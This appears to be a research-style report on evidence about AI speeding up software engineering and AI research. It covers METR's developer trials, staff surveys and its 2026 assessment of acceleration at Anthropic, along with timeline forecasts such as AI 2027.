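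The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the factors were specific to large, mature projects with strict standards, where the developers already knew the code better than any AI did. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result therefore doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, and it is a poor guide to the effects of the much stronger tools of 2026. But experienced developers in the study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

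### Why later trials are harder

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026), in an update on the results, reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

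METR considers the second set of numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. These are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

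The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem, since one participant later said he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Time also became harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

Without a usable comparison group, researchers have tried to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) analyzed its own staff's Claude Code sessions and estimated that seven people completed their tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. Epoch AI asked three AI models to judge the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. In the third quarter of 2025, 0.7% of the contributors' working days produced work that would have taken an experienced engineer at least 24 hours. That share rose to 8.2% by the second quarter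 of 2026.

Both methods give upper limits on the true gain, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) illustrates this in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that another developer usually reviews before they are merged. AI helps only with the pull requests, and the value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

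| Measure of the gain | Pull requests take 1/2 as long | Pull requests take 1/5 as long |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time the old mix of tasks takes without AI | 33% | 67% |
| Increase in the value of a day's work | 41% | 124% |
| Extra time the new mix would have taken without AI | 50% | 200% |

The bottom row is what someone measures by estimating how long finished work would have taken by hand. The middle row is closer to researcher uplift. The gap between them grows as AI gets faster, so studies of finished work increasingly overstate the uplift.

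### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

Company records don't depend on faulty memories, but they measure the amount of code rather than its value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

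Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher whose note supplied the formula for researcher uplift in the first section, tried to work out how much more research an eightfold rise implies. If a researcher used to spend half of their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the formula gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa also tried other values, using:

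U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

U is researcher uplift, M the increase in code output, g how many times as fast AI makes each hour of coding, σ the elasticity and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the results are:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
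| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. They then have much more time for everything else. If extra code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the output. The near-perfect balance is a coincidence and wouldn't hold if the rise were much larger or smaller than eightfold.

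The calculation is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI may speed up routine scripts more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. With 1.83 as a rough central value, Anthropic's real increase would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08.

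Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It then more than tripled, though the models didn't become much wordier.

Low-value code is harder to adjust for. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but they may write extra code because writing it has become fun. Some of Anthropic's merged code also goes into its products, where it may attract customers without improving the next model.

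Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush, who co-led METR's first trial, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this range by checking how much of a sample of its code it could delete without losing anything useful.

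### The fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

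Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, takes the figure seriously enough to ask what would follow from it. On a literal reading, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He estimates the effect on algorithms with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

pace of algorithmic progress = (uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

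He then assumes that two-thirds of overall progress comes from algorithms and the rest from growing training compute. The table applies his method to three estimates of uplift, with compute held fixed.

| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's own guess) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |

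Even a true fourfold gain would less than double the overall pace, because compute would limit it. The weights are uncertain, though. Greenblatt considers a weight on labour of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would multiply the overall pace by 1.3 or 2.1.

If Greenblatt came to believe the fourfold figure, he would cut his median estimate of the time until the automated coder from four years to about 1.3. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress from then on. So a forecaster who thinks compute bottlenecks are severe can still expect superhuman coding much sooner after seeing good evidence of a high uplift.

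Greenblatt thinks a fourfold uplift is very unlikely. He believes well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He also criticises the company for publishing the number without explaining what it asked or how long people spent answering.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

People asked how much AI speeds them up may misunderstand the question as well as misjudge the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking both how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

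The time AI saves can overstate how much it adds to research. An academic might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and work at the usual speed for the rest of the week. Without AI, the same output would have taken 3.9 weeks. But the academic would never have built the site by hand, and it may add very little to their research. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff counted this kind of extra work in their answers, although the company's wording about projects they would have worked on anyway should have discouraged it.

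The survey also contains signs that people exaggerate how much AI increases the value of their work. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know about the trial in which developers misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among developers who felt faster. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so this comparison is only suggestive.

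Enthusiastic AI users may be more willing to answer a long survey about AI, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Anthropic's polls of its own staff avoid this problem when most people respond, but some have been very small. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

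METR still thinks surveys are useful, because they are cheap and companies can run them on models that outsiders can't test. It recommends asking managers how much more valuable their staff's work has become. Repeating the same questions over time would also help, because if people consistently exaggerate, that would distort the size of the reported gains more than the trend.

### Where faster coding gets stuck

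Even if developers write several times as much code, someone has to decide whether to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The paper compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

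The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing, doubling after about nine months of use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and pull requests got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

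The extra output put pressure on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before and increasingly approved them without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The company got past the bottleneck mainly by relying less on human attention. The data so far show no obvious harm, since developers had to undo or repair merged changes no more often than before. But these measures would not capture problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

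Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and gives it as an example of Amdahl's law. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. StrongDM, a software company, goes further by forbidding human review in its instructions to agents, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

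Gains can also shrink after review. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

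| Measure | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

From these figures, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that value, if code and human effort had equal weight, doubling the code that reaches a stage would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. They also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had risen but people's total use of them had not.

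Counting releases probably understates the gain, because each release may contain more features than before. An elasticity this low is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's calculation. If it applied to coding and other work at Anthropic, his formula would imply that AI had made coding about 270 times as fast. Kwa treats such implausible speeds as evidence that the elasticity is at least 0.5. A sceptic could instead accept the low elasticity and conclude that Anthropic's engineers are writing a lot of code with little value.

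### From ordinary software to AI research

AI could be more useful for research code than for commercial software. Researchers often write a new script for one experiment and never use it again. He and colleagues found that gains were largest in codebases created since 2022 and barely present in older ones, while METR's first trial took place entirely in mature projects. Researchers also don't need customers to adopt their code, so they avoid much of the loss between writing code and getting people to use it.

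Review also matters because a mistake in an experiment can produce a false result that misleads later work, even if the program runs perfectly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a person other than the author. For contributors who appeared to run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public code may not reflect practice inside the leading companies, but AI developers seem to be making the same trade as the company He and colleagues studied.

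AI is most impressive in research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain here doesn't mean real training runs could go 52 times as fast.

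The evidence on research judgement is less favourable than Claude Mythos Preview's 64% win rate against human researchers suggests. Anthropic measured that rate by asking the model for the next step at 129 moments chosen because the researcher was about to go off course. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both sets of answers. Catching some of a researcher's mistakes is valuable, but a company that always followed the model's advice would also abandon many good ideas.

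Anthropic has also tested agents on a complete research problem: whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Finding out why would require experiments on larger models, where compute and training time matter much more than coding speed.

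## Whether AI companies' overall progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up research across a whole company, the company's models should improve faster than they used to. Measuring that rate of improvement avoids most of the problems with surveys and counts of merged code, but companies keep the best data secret. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to much of its own data, and METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

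### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

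The blogger Zvi quotes METR's summary of the information it had access to in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

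METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

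Zvi infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says much of the hidden evidence is open to several interpretations. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### How much faster the models improved

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

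METR's overall judgement also draws on the hidden evidence. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some remaining disagreement within the team.

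METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times. The remaining 0.18 could come from other causes, such as a larger staff or more compute for experiments.

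Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

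### What the index can miss

AECI covers tasks with clear goals that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Models could improve twice as fast on gradable tasks while their research judgement improves at its old pace. The index can also understate progress. METR found evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, according to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

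The acceleration of 1.9 is a ratio of two growth rates, so an error in the earlier rate matters as much as an error in the recent one. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 19 points in the past year and seemed to gain 10 points per year before that. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points per year, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

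Epoch AI's public index shows the same sensitivity. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 12 points a year between the first two models and about 16 between the last two, or about 1.4 times as fast. But Epoch's September 2026 analysis puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was only 1.1 times as fast as that trend, partly because the trend includes the same period.

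These figures describe the best models from any company, so Anthropic could have accelerated more than the industry did. Anthropic might also have been catching up after a slow start. METR lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Epoch's public index also leaves out Anthropic's newest models. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. According to Zvi, the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and including recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Companies finish training models before they release them, so dating old models by their release and new ones by the end of training would exaggerate recent progress.

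Zvi concedes that, judging by the public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged. That would lead to a very different forecast. If one breakthrough supplied 0.9 years of extra progress, the past year would average 1.9 times the old rate, but the next year would return to the old rate. Zvi argues that the internal models rule this out, though readers can only partly check that because the supporting measures are hidden.

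Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning models already get nearly everything right. A few hard questions then determine much of the score, which makes the growth rate less certain. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

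### Twelvefold productivity and a 1.9-fold pace

METR also asked Anthropic's staff how much AI helped them, using interviews and informal Slack polls. Those using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 exists because training compute also improves models, and its growth did not speed up. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, overall progress can be 1.9 times as fast only if software progress is 2.8 times as fast, since 1.9 is the average of 1 and 2.8. For the ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, software progress would have to be 2 and 4.6 times as fast. Cotra similarly estimates that doubling the overall pace requires software progress to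 be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Scarce experiment compute could explain the rest. The table applies the production functions from the dispute over compute to a twelvefold gain in labour, assuming the gain comes with no extra experiment compute.

| How labour and compute combine | Software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| ρ = −0.2, equal weights | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
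| ρ = −0.4, equal weights | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, weight of 0.3 on labour | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |

The last row is close to Anthropic's earlier view. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported in March, which implies a weight on labour of about 0.3.

All four results fall within METR's interval, so the twelvefold figure could be accurate, with limited compute preventing most of that gain from speeding up overall progress. The comparison can't show how severe the bottleneck is, because moderate and strong complementarity imply nearly the same pace at this level of uplift.

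Cotra reaches a similar answer by starting from the speedup and working out how much labour it would take. If labour and compute are equally important, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but notes that it fits the staff's reports well.

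Her allowance for harder problems may be too small. By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both used to triple each year. At 2.8 times that pace, efficiency would rise about 22-fold in a year. If the returns to research are about 1, as those figures suggest, research effort would also have to grow 22-fold to keep the pace steady. With a twelvefold uplift, it would grow only about tenfold, which is the usual tripling of inputs multiplied by the 3.5 in the table's first row. Either the returns are higher than those figures suggest, other inputs grew faster than usual, or the index overstates how much the algorithms improved. METR writes that a large acceleration would be surprising, because it would probably require remarkable growth in other inputs.

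The gap may instead mean that staff overstate how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and people answering quick polls can count work they would never have done by hand. When an earlier Anthropic system card reported a median uplift of 2 for heavy users, a commenter in a forum discussion posted by wunan flatly refused to believe it, citing the METR trial.

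If the real uplift is only fourfold, labour would need a weight of 0.74 for software progress to be 2.8 times as fast, slightly above the 0.7 that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. In his note for METR, Kwa's central estimate from merged code is an uplift of 2.5, which could not produce the acceleration through extra labour even if compute had no weight. So exaggerated self-reports would not by themselves support the bottleneck argument. If the 1.9 figure is right, a smaller uplift means that compute holds research back less than most models assume, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

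The two figures also cover different periods. The figure of twelve is for the newest model in autumn 2026, while 1.9 is an average since October 2025, and staff reported much smaller gains earlier in that period. If the uplift averaged fivefold, Cobb-Douglas with equal weights would give an average overall pace 1.6 times the old one. The current pace would then be well above the year's average. METR does report signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and lists this as a reason its estimate could be too low.

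### Whether METR found a bottleneck

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. It is not confident in its current assessment and warns that it may be missing important bottlenecks. Because Anthropic removed the analysis, outsiders can't see how close any of the limits might be.

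Zvi summarises the finding as "no clear bottlenecks in the way", which is stronger than METR's wording. METR was asking whether something would prevent further progress, whereas the bottleneck argument is mostly about how much extra progress each gain in labour brings. A shortage of chips could already be offsetting most of a twelvefold uplift while models continue to improve at twice the old pace.

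The finding is also weak evidence about what happens when AI labour grows another hundredfold. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, unlimited labour would make software progress 5.7 times as fast as before and overall progress about 3.3 times as fast. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old rate could therefore still accelerate, and might not see signs of a limit for some time.

METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's evidence is relevant to whether the acceleration could continue, but a single year at roughly twice the old pace isn't enough to show that each gain will be larger than the last.

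### Why Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower

METR's result seems to contradict what Anthropic had been telling the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

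The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, still did not claim that progress had doubled in speed. According to Zvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That is compatible with METR's estimate of 1.9 and matches the lower end of its confidence interval. So the change between September and November came largely from newer internal models and from how each organisation described an uncertain number close to 2. It is not evidence that research suddenly became much faster in the autumn.

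Anthropic had a reason to care about the exact number. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic meets the threshold under two conditions:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

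Anthropic's baseline differs slightly from METR's. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much was higher than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, a 1.9-fold acceleration on METR's measure would be smaller on Anthropic's. If AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the acceleration could instead be larger on Anthropic's measure.

In its prospectus, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models at that time were low. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

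The result also surprised some well-informed outsiders. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result upward.

### Evidence from day-to-day research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

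This automation index measures who leads the work, not how quickly it gets done. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from the other 74%, where people lead and AI assists. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, but it means the index can grow rapidly without the pace of progress growing as rapidly.

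OpenAI has described its progress through two milestones, neither of which shows how fast its models are improving compared with the past. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress".

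Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally contradict the benchmarks. He writes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in it. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's internal systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

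This is a serious objection to treating AECI as a measure of research ability, but a weaker one to METR's conclusion, which applies to well-specified tasks at a different company. An AI that can finish only short pieces of real research could still help researchers work faster, and the models they build could then improve faster on benchmarks. But if AI improves slowly at messy work, the acceleration METR measured may not extend to the judgement and long projects required of a superhuman AI researcher.

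Naam says he uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its threshold.

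## How the forecasts have fared and how much delay bottlenecks add

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have regularly compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. In early 2026 they judged that AI was progressing at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they concluded that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

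### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores 15 numerical predictions, where 100% means that events kept pace with the scenario. The overall score was 58–66%, depending on the method. This score is an average across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%.

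| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the forecast pace |

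The time horizon scores only 0.66 against the graph the forecasters had originally shared, which contained an error.

The research progress multiplier, the measure most directly affected by bottlenecks, scored 17%. One of the graders explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the forecasters now think AI helped much less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimates for the end of 2025 are close to their original estimates for the beginning of that year. The low score is therefore weak evidence that AI's contribution was growing slowly.

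Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey about 2025, participants predicted a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much in response to the missed benchmarks. Two people can expect the same scores but disagree about how close those scores bring AI to human ability.

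The graders turn a score into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline to match the measured pace. At 75% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 28 months, so full coding automation would arrive in the summer of 2027. At 65%, AI 2027's transition from coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifts that transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

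Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the score to 70–90% in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because they changed their method, for example by dropping the old benchmark predictions. Lengthening the whole timeline is also a crude way to forecast, because it slows every stage by the same proportion, while a bottleneck such as scarce compute would probably slow the later stages more.

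### How the dates moved

The table tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, which are for the automated coder unless marked otherwise. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | n/a |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Diminishing returns, less help from AI, scarcer compute |
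| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's report on Anthropic |

Bottleneck assumptions affected forecasts most in 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. In December, slower research and scarcer inputs accounted for about four of the five years between the old and new models' dates. Lifland's own median for coding moved only about two years because he had never fully trusted the old model, whose median was December 2028 when his was 2030.

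The forecast changes in April 2026 had little to do with bottlenecks. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, reversing most of the delay added in December.

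METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending so heavily on time horizons. Changing how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33.

By August, the AI Futures Project had found a method it liked better, based on how many times as fast AI makes coding at the leading companies. If that speed-up is u₀ today and the gain above 1 doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

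u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain (the speed-up minus 1), and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the date would be November 2027. With the five-month doubling time but a starting speed-up of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

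This simple version has no term for compute, experiments or data. The full model includes compute, and Lifland still moves his date later to allow for data shortages. The August update added the time needed to retrain models, which lowers the chance of very fast progress once the automated coder arrives.

### The forecasts after METR's report

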